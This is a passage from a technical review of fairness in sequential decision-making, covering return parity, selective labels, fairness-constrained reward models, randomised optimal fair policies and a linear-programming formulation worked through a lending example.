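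Both gradients on the right are ordinary policy gradients, so standard methods can estimate them. In effect, each approval counts as $+1$ and each application as minus the group's current rate. For group A in the example, an approved application adds $1 - 0.11 = 0.89$ and a refused one subtracts 0.11. Both amounts are divided by 101, and they are the same whichever year the application arrives.

Xu and colleagues then maximise the decision-maker's return minus $\alpha$ times the squared gap in benefit rates. This penalty doesn't guarantee that the gap falls below a chosen tolerance. Supply and demand are each linear in the occupancy measure, but the difference between two supply-to-demand ratios generally isn't. Unlike with return parity, the fair occupancy measures therefore need not form a convex set, and gradient ascent can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

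In their lending simulation, the gap was 0.02, 87.5 per cent lower than for a learner that ignored fairness. In a task where the system divides 30 units of attention among five sites to discover incidents, their method had the smallest gap and the highest reward of the four they compared. Larger values of $\alpha$ even raised the reward slightly in this task, but they slowed learning.

### Effects of group membership along chosen paths

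Return parity and the benefit rate both compare what groups receive, whatever the cause of the difference. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, count only differences that arise through certain causes. They draw a causal graph with a copy of each variable for every time step. In their lending example, group membership affects an applicant's initial finances, group membership and current finances affect the lender's decision, and current finances and the decision affect the applicant's finances at the next step.

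The designer sorts applicants' attributes into two kinds. An attribute is "irrelevant" if the lender may justifiably use it and the lender's decisions do not influence it. If occupation meets both conditions, differences in approval that arise through occupation don't count as unfair. All other attributes are "relevant". Long-term unfairness is the effect of group membership on the decision at a target step $t^*$ along paths that pass through relevant attributes and earlier decisions.

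In the simplest graph, one can compute long-term unfairness by simulating two populations. One starts with the finances typical of group A and the other with those typical of group B, but the lender's model treats everyone as a member of the same group. The long-term unfairness is the difference between the two approval rates at step $t^*$. A separate constraint limits the direct influence of group membership on the decision at each step. Unlike return parity, the long-term measure is not averaged over time, so a gap that closes by step $t^*$ counts as fair however large it was before.

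Each new model changes the population on which one has to judge it. Hu and Zhang deal with this by repeated risk minimisation, a procedure from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. One trains a model, works out what population would result from using it, trains again on that population, and continues until the model stops changing:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right].$$

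Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)$ for the population that results from using model $k$, and $\ell$ for the loss.

Hu and Zhang prove that this converges if the population doesn't react too strongly to the model. Let $\nu$ be the most that the population can shift per unit change in $\theta$, $\kappa$ the least curvature of the loss in $\theta$, and $L$ a bound on how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data and the parameters. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) both give the condition as $\nu < \kappa/L$. Hu and Zhang print $L/\kappa$ instead, which is a looser condition that doesn't guarantee convergence. Their bound on $\nu$ grows in proportion to $t^*-1$, so the condition is harder to meet when the target step is further ahead. They concede that the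 condition may be difficult to satisfy in practice, although their algorithm converged in simulations where the population reacted weakly enough.

When the procedure converges, it has reached a stable model, meaning one that is best for the population it produces. But another model might do much better on the population that it produces. Miller and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the data are a single number $z = \nu\theta$ and the loss is $-L\theta z + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\theta^2$. With $L = \kappa = 1$ and $\nu = 0.75$, the condition for convergence holds. Each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so the model converges to $\theta = 0$. But the loss after the data have reacted is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$. Retraining fails here because it treats $z$ as fixed, although a larger $\theta$ would also raise $z$. Perdomo and colleagues prove that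 stable and optimal models lie close together when the population reacts weakly enough.

In fair lending, a stable model may not be an optimal fair policy for two further reasons. Hu and Zhang replace the fairness constraints with penalties, and warn that the result may be less fair than the user required. They also compute the accuracy part of the loss on the original data throughout, so training doesn't account for how decisions affect the lender's future applicants.

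In five-step simulated loan data, their model's long-term gap at the last step was 0.002, against 0.34 for a model without fairness constraints and 0.48 for one under static demographic parity. Their model was 69 per cent accurate at that step, compared with 92 per cent for the unconstrained model. They gave the algorithm the true rule for how applicants' finances change. A lender would have to estimate that rule, and errors in the estimate would affect the measured gap.

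### Outcomes that only approval reveals

A lender always knows whom it approved, so it can measure return parity in approvals directly. But it must grant a loan to find out whether the applicant can repay. This problem, called selective labels, affects any fairness measure that depends on repayment.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equality between groups among accepted applicants does not imply equality in the whole population. Comparing only accepted applicants cannot reveal a violation of equality of opportunity, because the approval rate among them is 100 per cent in every group. The measured gap is therefore zero even if the lender turned away almost every creditworthy member of one group.

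The lender can instead predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose it wants to compare the share of each group that is able to repay. Let $r_z$ be the share of group $z$ that it rejects, and $e_z$ the average amount by which it overestimates these people's chance of repaying. Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + r_A e_A - r_B e_B.$$

Suppose 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B can repay a loan. The lender predicts A's repayment correctly, but it rejects half of B and overestimates the repayment chances of those it rejects by 20 percentage points. Its estimate for B is then also 60 per cent, so the estimated gap is zero when the true gap is 10 points. An algorithm that minimises the estimated gap may find such policies without anyone intending it, by rejecting more of the people whose repayment chances the predictor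 overestimates.

The same thing happens to returns. If $\hat\rho$ is the estimated individual reward and $\rho$ the true one, then

$$\hat G_A^\pi - \hat G_B^\pi = \left(G_A^\pi - G_B^\pi\right) + \left(E_A^\pi - E_B^\pi\right),$$

where $E_z^\pi$ is the discounted average of the error $\hat\rho - \rho$ over the states and actions that members of group $z$ encounter. An error that is the same for everyone cancels. One that differs between groups can hide a gap or create a false one. Because $E_z^\pi$ depends on the policy, checking the errors under the old policy isn't enough: the new one may send people into states where the estimates are worse. Parity of estimated return within $\epsilon$ guarantees true parity only within $\epsilon + |E_A^\pi - E_B^\pi|$.

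Valdrighi and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule for their setting. The true gap at each step stays below 0.05 if the estimated gap and the combined prediction error, weighted by the rejection rates, are each below 0.025. They bound the error on rejected applicants using data on accepted ones, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. This requires that everyone the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. A bank with a fixed cut-off doesn't meet this requirement, because it never lends to people below the cut-off and so learns nothing about them. To meet it, the bank must occasionally lend to people it would prefer to refuse.

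In their lending simulation, the true gap in equality of opportunity was 0.03 under the new method. Three existing fairness methods that measured the gap among accepted applicants ended with gaps between 0.30 and 0.41, with Xu and colleagues' method at 0.30. The reported reward, which includes a starting stock of 1,000, was 1,246 for the new method and 1,625 for a lender that ignored fairness, so the fair lender gained about 60 per cent less. A variant that always rejected applicants with less than a 25 per cent chance of approval broke the exploration requirement, but its gap was still only 0.05. In a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to equalise exam success, no method reduced the gap below 0.12.

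### Rewards learned from human preferences

Language models present a similar problem, because developers often train them on an estimated reward. People choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, argue that prejudiced annotators and unrepresentative samples bias the reward model, and that training passes this bias on to the language model.

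Their remedy constrains the reward model. For each demographic group, they average the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. In the demographic parity version, these averages may differ between groups only by a small tolerance. They prove that the trained reward model meets its constraints up to a margin. Part of that margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the smallest group's sample size, so halving that part takes four times as much data from that group.

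A second theorem connects the reward to the final policy. If the same language model is trained once on the constrained reward and once on an ordinary one, with the same penalty for drifting from the original model, the first policy's unfairness exceeds the second's by at most that margin. This doesn't ensure that either policy is fair. Choi and colleagues didn't test the theorem directly, because they used the reward model to pick answers or rank sampled responses and didn't retrain the language model by reinforcement learning. On questions designed to reveal stereotypes, where the context was too ambiguous to give an answer, the parity constraint reduced Gemma-2-2B's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8 and its accuracy from 63.9 to 63.2 per cent.

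The constraint equalises agreement with recorded choices, which may poorly reflect what benefits people. Suppose the reward model agrees with the recorded choices 80 per cent of the time for both groups, but those choices match users' real interests in 95 per cent of comparisons for group A and 75 per cent for group B. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reward model favours the better response 77 per cent of the time for A and 65 per cent for B. Detecting this gap requires evidence, separate from the preference data, of what benefits each group.

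### Equal means, unequal distributions

Even a correctly measured mean can hide inequality within a group, as when half the members always get a loan and the other half never do. The occupancy measure generally can't reveal this either, because it determines the mean return but not whether the same people get the loans each time.

In *Fair Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero train a system to predict the whole distribution of returns, with a penalty meant to make different groups' distributions more similar. They apply it to a simulation of ten years of blood-pressure treatment, measuring returns in quality-adjusted life years. An algorithm sorts patients into resilient, neutral and vulnerable groups by their risk of heart attack and stroke.

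Without the penalty, the three groups averaged 9.74, 7.93 and 5.11 quality-adjusted years. With the heaviest penalty in the published comparison, they averaged 8.01, 7.34 and 6.19, so the vulnerable group gained about one year and the resilient group lost about 1.7. Current clinical guidelines produced an even smaller average gap between groups but left all three worse off, at 5.41, 4.51 and 3.83 years.

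All these figures are means, so they don't show whether the distributions moved closer together. The penalty is also an imperfect measure of difference, because it is the cross-entropy between two groups' distributions, $-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$, which can be positive even when the distributions are identical. It is zero when both groups are certain to get the same return, but about 2.3 when both have the same ten equally likely returns. Chen and Marrero's method can thus favour predictable returns as well as equal returns across groups.

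Even if two groups had identical distributions of returns, people within a group could still have unfairly unequal chances. A lender could hold a lottery to choose half of group A to receive a loan every year, with the rest receiving none, and choose half of group B by neighbourhood instead. The distributions of returns would be identical, although everyone in A had an equal chance of being chosen and half of B had no chance.

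## When a fair policy exists and what form the best one takes

Without a fairness constraint, a discounted decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy, and at least one best policy is deterministic, meaning it picks a single action in each state. Wen and colleagues use one small example with $\gamma = 1/2$ to prove that neither property is guaranteed when returns must be equal.

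Members of the majority start in a state that pays them nothing. At the next step they move to a state that pays them 1 at every step for ever, whatever the decision-maker does. Their normalised return is therefore fixed at

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(0+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right)=\tfrac12.$$

Members of the minority also receive no reward at first, but the decision-maker has one choice to make for them. Action 1 sends a person to a state with a reward of 2 at every step, and action 0 sends them to a state with no reward. A deterministic policy gives the minority a return of either 1 or 0, but fairness requires 1/2. If the decision-maker picks action 1 with probability $q$, the minority's return is $q$, so the only fair policy picks each action with probability 1/2.

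If the reward of 2 is changed to 0, the minority's return is 0 under every policy and the majority's is still 1/2, so no fair policy exists.

Chi and colleagues show that the unavoidable gap can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a person in state 1 receives $c(1-\gamma)$ at every step, a person in state 2 receives nothing, and nobody changes state. One group starts in state 1 and the other in state 2, so their unnormalised returns are $c$ and 0 under any policies. A larger $c$ requires larger rewards, so its size is only a matter of units. The example is extreme because one group always gets the highest possible reward and the other always gets the lowest.

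### A test for whether parity is possible

All these cases depend on whether the decision-maker can choose a policy for each group separately. This is possible if nobody changes group, the policy may use the group label, and no shared budget links the groups.

A group's return is a linear function on the polytope of achievable occupancy measures, so the returns that group $z$ can receive form a closed interval from a minimum $m_z$ to a maximum $M_z$. Solving an ordinary decision problem with the individual reward as the objective gives $M_z$, and minimising the same reward gives $m_z$. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) note in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that the corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, so deterministic policies attain both ends of the interval. Returns in between may require randomisation.

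Exact parity is possible if and only if the intervals share a point. With a tolerance, the condition for any number of groups is

$$\max_z m_z \;\le\; \min_z M_z + \epsilon.$$

If this holds, every group's interval includes a return between $\min_z M_z$ and $\min_z M_z + \epsilon$, and the decision-maker can choose those returns. Otherwise, some group's lowest possible return is more than $\epsilon$ above another group's highest.

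| Process | Returns of one group | Returns of the other | Smallest workable tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, original | 1/2 only | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Wen and colleagues, with the reward changed | 1/2 only | 0 only | 1/2 |
| Chi and colleagues (unnormalised) | $c$ only | 0 only | $c$ |
| Earlier lending example, no loans in poor standing | 0 to 0.36 | 0 to 0.22 | 0 |

In the lending example, parity is possible because the lender can always refuse everyone. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a fair policy is good for the people it affects.

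If the policy cannot use the group label, overlapping intervals do not guarantee that a fair policy exists. Suppose all applicants have the same record and a loan is worth 0.5 to each of them. Members of A also get 0.2 from elsewhere, and members of B get 0.3, so the intervals run from 0.2 to 0.7 for A and from 0.3 to 0.8 for B. A lender that can use the label can give both groups an average of 0.7 by approving everyone in A and 80 per cent of B. A lender that cannot use it must approve both groups at the same rate, which always leaves a gap of 0.1.

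A similar problem arises when people change groups. The test still works if the policy can use each person's starting group. If it is given only the current group, it must treat a newcomer to B like a long-standing member with the same record, so the two groups' returns can no longer be chosen independently.

### The condition of Chi and colleagues

Chi and colleagues propose a different test, based on Farkas' lemma. According to this lemma, a list of linear inequalities either has a non-negative solution or contains a conflict, which one can expose by adding the inequalities together with suitable non-negative weights. They apply it to the standard inequalities for the value of a state,

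$$V_z(s) \ge r_z(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_z(s' \mid s,a)\,V_z(s'),$$

together with the requirement that the groups' average starting values differ by at most $\epsilon$. Let $y_z(s,a)$ be the weights on the value inequalities, $b_A$ and $b_B$ the weights on the two sides of the parity requirement, and $D_z$ the starting distribution of group $z$. The condition is that for every choice of non-negative weights there is a state $s'$ with

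$$\sum_a y_A(s',a) - \gamma\sum_{s,a}y_A(s,a)P_A(s' \mid s,a) > (b_A-b_B)\,D_A(s'),$$

the mirror-image inequality for B, and a total weighted reward of at most $(b_A+b_B)\epsilon$. Chi and colleagues conclude that the optimal policies then satisfy return parity.

As printed, the condition can never hold, because when all the weights are zero the strict inequalities become $0 > 0$. The proof negates the lemma incorrectly. To rule out a conflict, at least one of the inequalities must hold for each choice of weights, but the proposition requires all three at once.

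Correcting this does not produce a useful test, because the corrected condition would hold for every pair of processes, including the pair that shows parity to be impossible. The value inequalities only require $V_z$ to be at least the best achievable return, so one can always add a constant to one group's values until the groups match. In the two-state example, setting every value in both groups to $c$ satisfies all the inequalities, although no policy gives the second group anything. The interval test works because it compares returns that policies can achieve.

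### Rewards that depend only on the action

Wen and colleagues show that a fair policy exists whenever the individual reward depends on the action but not on the state, so that $\rho(s,a)=\tilde\rho(a)$. For example, counting every loan as 1 and every refusal as 0 meets this condition. A policy that uses the same probabilities $\tilde\pi(a)$ in every state then gives everyone an expected reward of $\sum_a \tilde\pi(a)\tilde\rho(a)$ per step, so all groups have the same return. In the test, every group's interval runs from the smallest $\tilde\rho(a)$ to the largest.

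The assumption is stronger than necessary. It is enough that one action gives everyone the same reward in every state, because the decision-maker can always choose it. If a refusal is worth 0 to everybody, parity is possible even when a loan is worth more to some people than to others. Parity is impossible only when people's rewards include advantages that the decision-maker cannot affect. For example, a lender can always equalise approvals, but it may be unable to equalise wealth if some people inherited more than others.

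The policies in the proof are crude. A lender following one would approve people at the same rate regardless of their credit records. The theorem also states that a best fair policy exists, but the proof shows only that a fair one does.

### Why a best fair policy exists

An optimal fair policy exists in any discounted process with finitely many states and actions and fixed groups, provided that at least one fair policy exists. The achievable occupancy measures form a closed and bounded set, and each requirement $|G_i - G_j| \le \epsilon$ is equivalent to two non-strict linear inequalities, so the fair occupancy measures also form a closed and bounded set. This set is non-empty because a fair policy exists. The decision-maker's return is linear in the occupancy measure and therefore continuous, so it reaches a maximum on the set, and any measure that attains the maximum gives an optimal fair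 policy.

There may be no best fair policy if the rule requires a gap strictly below $\epsilon$, because a lender might always find a more profitable policy with a gap closer to $\epsilon$. The argument that a best policy exists can also fail when rewards are averaged over the long run.

Having a finite set of states matters less under discounting. In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) prove that an optimal policy exists for processes with countably infinite states, under mild continuity conditions, whenever some policy meets the constraints. The loan process of Wen and colleagues has countably infinite states because a credit record can grow without limit.

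### How much randomisation the best policy needs

An optimal fair policy may need to randomise, but it needs to do so in at most one state for two groups and at most $k-1$ states for $k$ groups.

*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) has a short counting proof of the general result, which adapts easily to parity. Suppose a process has $n$ states, each combining a group and a record. The occupancy measure must satisfy $n$ flow equations, and exact parity adds $k-1$ more, one for each group after the first. A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope, where at most as many entries are positive as there are equations, $n+k-1$. Each state needs one positive entry for the action taken there, and each state with a lottery needs at least one more, so at most $k-1$ states can have a lottery. States that the policy never visits drop out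 of both the equation count and the entry count.

With a tolerance there are more inequalities, two for each pair of groups, but at most $k-1$ of the binding ones are independent, so the limit stays the same. The limit also agrees with the standard theory in Altman's 1999 textbook on constrained Markov decision processes, from which *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives an optimal policy with at most as many randomised actions as constraints. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* gives the same bound for long-run averages, if every deterministic policy eventually keeps the process within a single recurring set of states.

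One state can still contain many people. In the earlier lending example, group A's 36 per cent approval rate comes from a lottery in only one state, but everyone in A starts in that state.

The lender could also run the lottery once for each member of A instead of once for each application. Denardo and colleagues show that with $K$ constraints, a single draw among at most $K+1$ deterministic policies can reproduce the occupancy measure of an optimal policy. In this example, the lender would always approve 61 per cent of members while they stay in good standing and never approve the other 39 per cent. Group returns and profit would be the same as with a fresh 36 per cent lottery for every application. But under repeated draws, about 89 per cent of applicants have received at least one loan after five applications, while under the single draw 39 per cent never receive one.

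Randomizing achieves parity only in expectation. If the decision-maker in Wen and colleagues' example flips one coin for the whole minority, the minority gets either 0 or 1, and the actual gap is 1/2 in both cases. If the decision-maker instead flips a separate coin for each of 100 people, the minority's average has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

The coin's odds also depend on the starting distribution. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that a constrained problem, unlike an ordinary one, may have no single policy that is best for every starting distribution. If half the majority started in the state with reward 1, the majority's return would rise to 0.75, and the coin would have to land on action 1 three times out of four.

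### If lotteries are forbidden

A ban on randomisation can leave the decision-maker worse off by as much as the difference between the best and the worst policy, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows with a two-state example. The ban also makes the problem much harder to solve. The same post proves that even deciding whether some deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard.

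The proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether $N$ towns joined by one-way roads have a round trip that visits every town exactly once. A deterministic policy picks one road out of each town. Let every departure from the home town earn a reward of 1. A route that starts at home and comes back every $m$ steps has return $1/(1-\gamma^m)$, which equals $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if the route visits all $N$ towns before coming back. To apply this to return parity, let the towns be the minority's states and fix the majority's return at $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. A deterministic policy is then exactly fair only if it follows a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

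Deterministic policies are easier to compute if they only need to be near-optimal. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) proves that such policies can be computed in polynomial time under constraints on expected values, resolving a question that had been open for nearly 25 years.

### Treating people by lottery

Under a randomised policy, two people from the same group with the same record can get different decisions by chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness sometimes requires this randomness. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person's claim to a good can persist even when someone else receives it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, picking one overrides the other's claim, while a lottery gives both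 a chance. On this view, a stronger claim should bring a better chance, but a slightly weaker claim should still bring some chance.

Brad Hooker objects that a lottery would be very unfair if someone who stood to lose a finger could win a medicine over someone who would die without it. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some of the goods to the strongest claimants outright and raffles the rest among people near the cut-off. In one simulation, this lowered expected utility by about 2 per cent and reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20 per cent, when there were more than two decision-makers.

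This defence applies only to scarce goods, so it covers only some of the lotteries that return parity produces. Nothing is scarce in the example of Wen and colleagues. The decision-maker could choose action 1 for the whole minority without taking anything from the majority, and the coin only lowers the minority's return from 1 to 1/2. Lending is closer to Broome's case if the lender's capital is limited. But return parity then sets the odds by group averages rather than by the strength of each applicant's claim, and applicants with a slightly worse record may have no chance.

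*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) lists two objections to randomising to achieve parity. The first is that it wastes information the decision-maker already has. This applies to a lender that approves everyone at the same rate, but not to an optimal fair policy, which randomises only among people whose records are identical in the model. The second is that the burden falls on whoever is unlucky, and this applies to an optimal fair policy too.

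Lotteries are also hard to explain to the people who lose them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* says that carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers can make such decisions reproducible, but that accountability and explainability remain problems. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that deterministic policies are often easier to verify, and that designers may prefer them even when a randomised policy does better on average.

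Research funders have nevertheless adopted lotteries. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council and the British Academy among those that draw at random from all proposals above a quality threshold. In these lotteries, a proposal can win while a clearly better one loses. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) adds that a small change in a score can cause a large jump in someone's chances. Optimal fair policies are prone to the same problem. With a lottery in only one state, the approval rate may go from 0 to 36 to 100 per cent across three neighbouring records. Smoothing these steps would require lotteries in more states, which would usually reduce profit.

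In some fields a lottery seems wrong however well it is designed. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because each defendant is owed a judgement on the facts of the case and is not competing with others for a scarce good. If only random decisions could achieve parity between groups of defendants, that would be a reason to give up exact parity in criminal justice.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, study how to replace a randomised classifier, which may give the same person different answers on different occasions, with a deterministic one. One method derives a fixed pseudo-random threshold from each person's data. It keeps the overall approval rate close to the intended one, but similar people often get opposite decisions. Another method draws a single threshold for everyone, which treats similar people alike but can miss the intended rate by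 a wide margin. If a fair policy randomises in only one state, everyone in that state has the same approval probability, so a single threshold accepts or rejects them all and the group's return misses its target.

Varying decisions over time can sometimes replace a lottery. The earlier lender that made a whole group wait three years for loans gave it a return of 0.729 without randomizing. If decisions don't change people's states and $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, a suitable schedule of approvals and refusals can produce any return between 0 and 1, with everyone in the group following the same schedule. A schedule would not help in the example of Wen and colleagues, because only the first decision matters there.

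## Computing the best fair policy when the dynamics are known

A lender that knows every transition probability and reward can compute an optimal fair policy exactly if nobody changes group and there are finitely many states. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2021) do this by linear programming, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Their paper, *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, is a revised version of *Fairness with Dynamics*.

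### The linear program

The unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure, one number $\lambda(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action. Wen and colleagues solve

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\lambda}\quad & \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a \lambda(s',a) = (1-\gamma)D(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\quad\text{for every } s',\\
& \left|\frac{1}{p_A}\sum_{s\in A}\sum_a\lambda(s,a)\rho(s,a)-\frac{1}{p_B}\sum_{s\in B}\sum_a\lambda(s,a)\rho(s,a)\right|\le\epsilon,\\
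& \lambda(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.
\end{aligned}$$

The objective is the lender's return. The flow equations, one for each state, ensure that $\lambda$ is the occupancy measure of some policy. The parity constraint limits the absolute difference between the two groups' individual returns, which can be written as two linear inequalities. Dividing each entry of the optimal $\lambda$ by the total for its state gives the policy.

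Wen and colleagues leave out the last line, which requires the entries to be non-negative, but Satija and colleagues include it. It is essential because, without it, the solver could assign a negative share of time to refusals and a correspondingly large positive share to loans, and the profit could grow without limit.

The objective and the flow equations are standard in the theory of constrained decision processes, where the constraints usually limit a total cost. Wen and colleagues observe that parity between groups is also linear in $\lambda$ when nobody changes group. The same method covers equality of opportunity and one-sided constraints. For example, a lender could require that B's return be at most $\epsilon$ below A's while letting B do better than A.

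### A lending example

In this example, a bank decides whether to lend to people in two groups of equal size, A and B, with $\gamma=0.9$. A loan is worth 1 to whoever receives it. Each person is in either a low or a high state. A loan to someone in the high state earns the bank 1 and leaves the person in that state. A loan to someone in the low state loses the bank 12 but moves the person to the high state permanently, perhaps because it pays for training. A refusal changes nothing. Everyone in A starts in the high state and everyone in B in the low state.

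Let $a$ be the share of time the bank spends granting loans to members of A, $x$ the share it spends granting them to members of B in the low state, and $h$ the share it spends granting them to members of B in the high state. Write $a_0$, $x_0$ and $h_0$ for the corresponding refusals. The flow equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
a+a_0 &= 0.05+0.9\,(a+a_0),\\
x+x_0 &= 0.05+0.9\,x_0,\\
h+h_0 &= 0.9\,x+0.9\,(h+h_0).
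\end{aligned}$$

The 0.05 in the equations for A and for B's low state is $(1-\gamma)$ times the half of the population that starts there. Nobody starts in B's high state, and people enter it only by receiving a loan in the low state. Solving the equations gives

$$a+a_0=0.5,\qquad x_0=0.5-10x,\qquad h+h_0=9x.$$

Since no share can be negative, $a$ is at most 0.5, $x$ at most 0.05 and $h$ at most $9x$. The bank's normalised return is $a-12x+h$, and the groups' returns are $G_A=2a$ and $G_B=2(x+h)$.

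Lending to someone in the high state is always profitable, and for members of B it also helps to close the gap, so the bank sets $h=9x$. Its return is then $a-3x$, and $G_B=20x$. In unnormalised terms, the first loan to a member of B loses 12 and later loans bring in $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$, for a net loss of 3 per person. Without a constraint, the bank therefore lends to all of A and none of B. If it discounted the future less, with $\gamma$ above about 0.92, profits from later loans would exceed the first loan's loss, and the bank would lend to B without a constraint.

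With a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the bank needs $2a-20x\le\epsilon$. It can reduce the gap by 0.1 by cutting A's return by 0.1, which lowers profit by 0.05, or by raising B's by 0.1, which lowers profit by only 0.015. It therefore keeps $a=0.5$ and sets $x=0.05(1-\epsilon)$, for a profit of $0.35+0.15\,\epsilon$. B spends a share $x+x_0=0.5-9x$ of the time in the low state, so the chance of a loan there is $x/(x+x_0)=(1-\epsilon)/(1+9\epsilon)$.

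| Tolerance | Chance of a loan in the low state | A's return | B's return | Bank's normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the bank approves only 29 per cent of applications from the low state, but B's return is 0.8 because applicants can apply again after a refusal and one approval secures every later loan. However, about 19 per cent of B have no loan after five applications. The policy randomises in one state, which the general bound for two groups allows.

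The profit formula also shows that loosening the tolerance raises the bank's profit by 0.15 per unit of tolerance. Solvers usually report this figure with the solution, as the "shadow price" of the parity constraint.

Here the cheapest way for the bank to comply happens to help B. If the first loan lost more than 19 instead of 12, cutting A's loans would be cheaper than lending to B, and under exact parity the bank would refuse everyone.

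### Why one optimises over shares of time

The set of fair policies isn't convex in the approval probabilities. In the lending example, approving everyone is exactly fair. Approving only members of B in the high state is also exactly fair, because nobody reaches that state under this policy and both groups get a return of zero. Averaging the two policies' approval probabilities gives a policy that approves half of A, half of B in the low state and all of B in the high state. A's return is then 0.5, but B's is 0.91, because a member of B who is approved once is always approved afterwards.

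Averaging the two occupancy measures instead gives both groups a return of exactly 0.5. The corresponding policy approves only 9 per cent of applicants in the low state.

The lack of convexity can trap algorithms that adjust the policy directly. Suppose the bank approves every applicant at the same rate $c$, which is exactly fair for any $c$. Its profit is

$$\frac{c\,(9c-5.5)}{1+9c}.$$

This is 0 at $c=0$, falls to about $-0.27$ near $c=0.17$, and rises to 0.35 at $c=1$. A bank that starts by refusing everyone and makes only small policy changes that raise its profit will never begin to lend. In the linear program, a point that no small change can improve is the best point overall, because the objective is linear and the feasible set is convex.

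It remains to show that the program solves the original problem. Wen and colleagues prove this in three steps.

The first step shows that a fair policy's occupancy measure satisfies every constraint. It satisfies the flow equations, as every occupancy measure does. Because nobody changes group, the program computes each group's true return, so the measure also satisfies the parity constraint.

The second step starts instead from any $\lambda$ that satisfies the constraints. The policy recovered from $\lambda$ has $\lambda$ as its occupancy measure. It is fair because $\lambda$ satisfies the parity constraint, and the policy's return equals the program's objective at $\lambda$.

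These steps match every fair policy to a feasible $\lambda$ with the same return, and vice versa. The two maximums are therefore equal, and the recovered policy is optimal among fair policies. If no fair policy exists, the solver reports that the program is infeasible.

The program is also small enough to solve efficiently. With 1,000 states and two actions, it has 2,000 unknowns, 1,000 flow equations and two parity inequalities. Known linear programming algorithms can solve it in time that grows at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.

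### Groups with different dynamics

Wen and colleagues define separability more narrowly, but their proof uses only the fact that nobody changes group. The program is therefore still exact if $P$ differs between groups, for instance because a default damages one group's records more than the other's.

Satija and colleagues write out such a version for episodes of $H$ steps. The unknowns are $d^z_h(\tilde s,a)$, the probability that a member of group $z$ has record $\tilde s$ and receives action $a$ at step $h$. At the first step these probabilities must match the group's starting distribution. After that, the flow equations are

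$$\sum_a d^z_h(\tilde s,a)=\sum_{\tilde s',a}P_{z,h-1}(\tilde s\mid\tilde s',a)\,d^z_{h-1}(\tilde s',a).$$

The pairwise parity constraints require no division by $p_z$, because each group's probabilities already sum to one at every step. Satija and colleagues prove that this program also returns an optimal fair policy.

Tracking the step makes the program $H$ times larger. Two groups with 1,000 records each, two actions and 50 steps give 200,000 unknowns. The number of parity constraints grows with the square of the number of groups, so ten groups need 90 inequalities. Adding two unknowns, $l$ and $u$, reduces this to 21, by requiring that every group's return lie between them and that $u-l\le\epsilon$.

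### Where the program breaks

The parity constraint is wrong when people change group. Suppose half the population starts in group A, half starts in group B, and everyone in A moves to B after one step. With $\gamma=0.9$, 5 per cent of discounted time is then spent in A and 95 per cent in B. If the lender approves every application, the program computes returns of $0.05/0.5=0.1$ for A and $0.95/0.5=1.9$ for B. This is a gap of 1.8, even though the lender treats both groups identically.

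Adding each person's starting group to the state fixes this, since the starting group never changes. The lender's policy may then treat two people differently because of a group that one of them has left. Wen and colleagues doubt whether such fairness constraints make sense when group membership can change.

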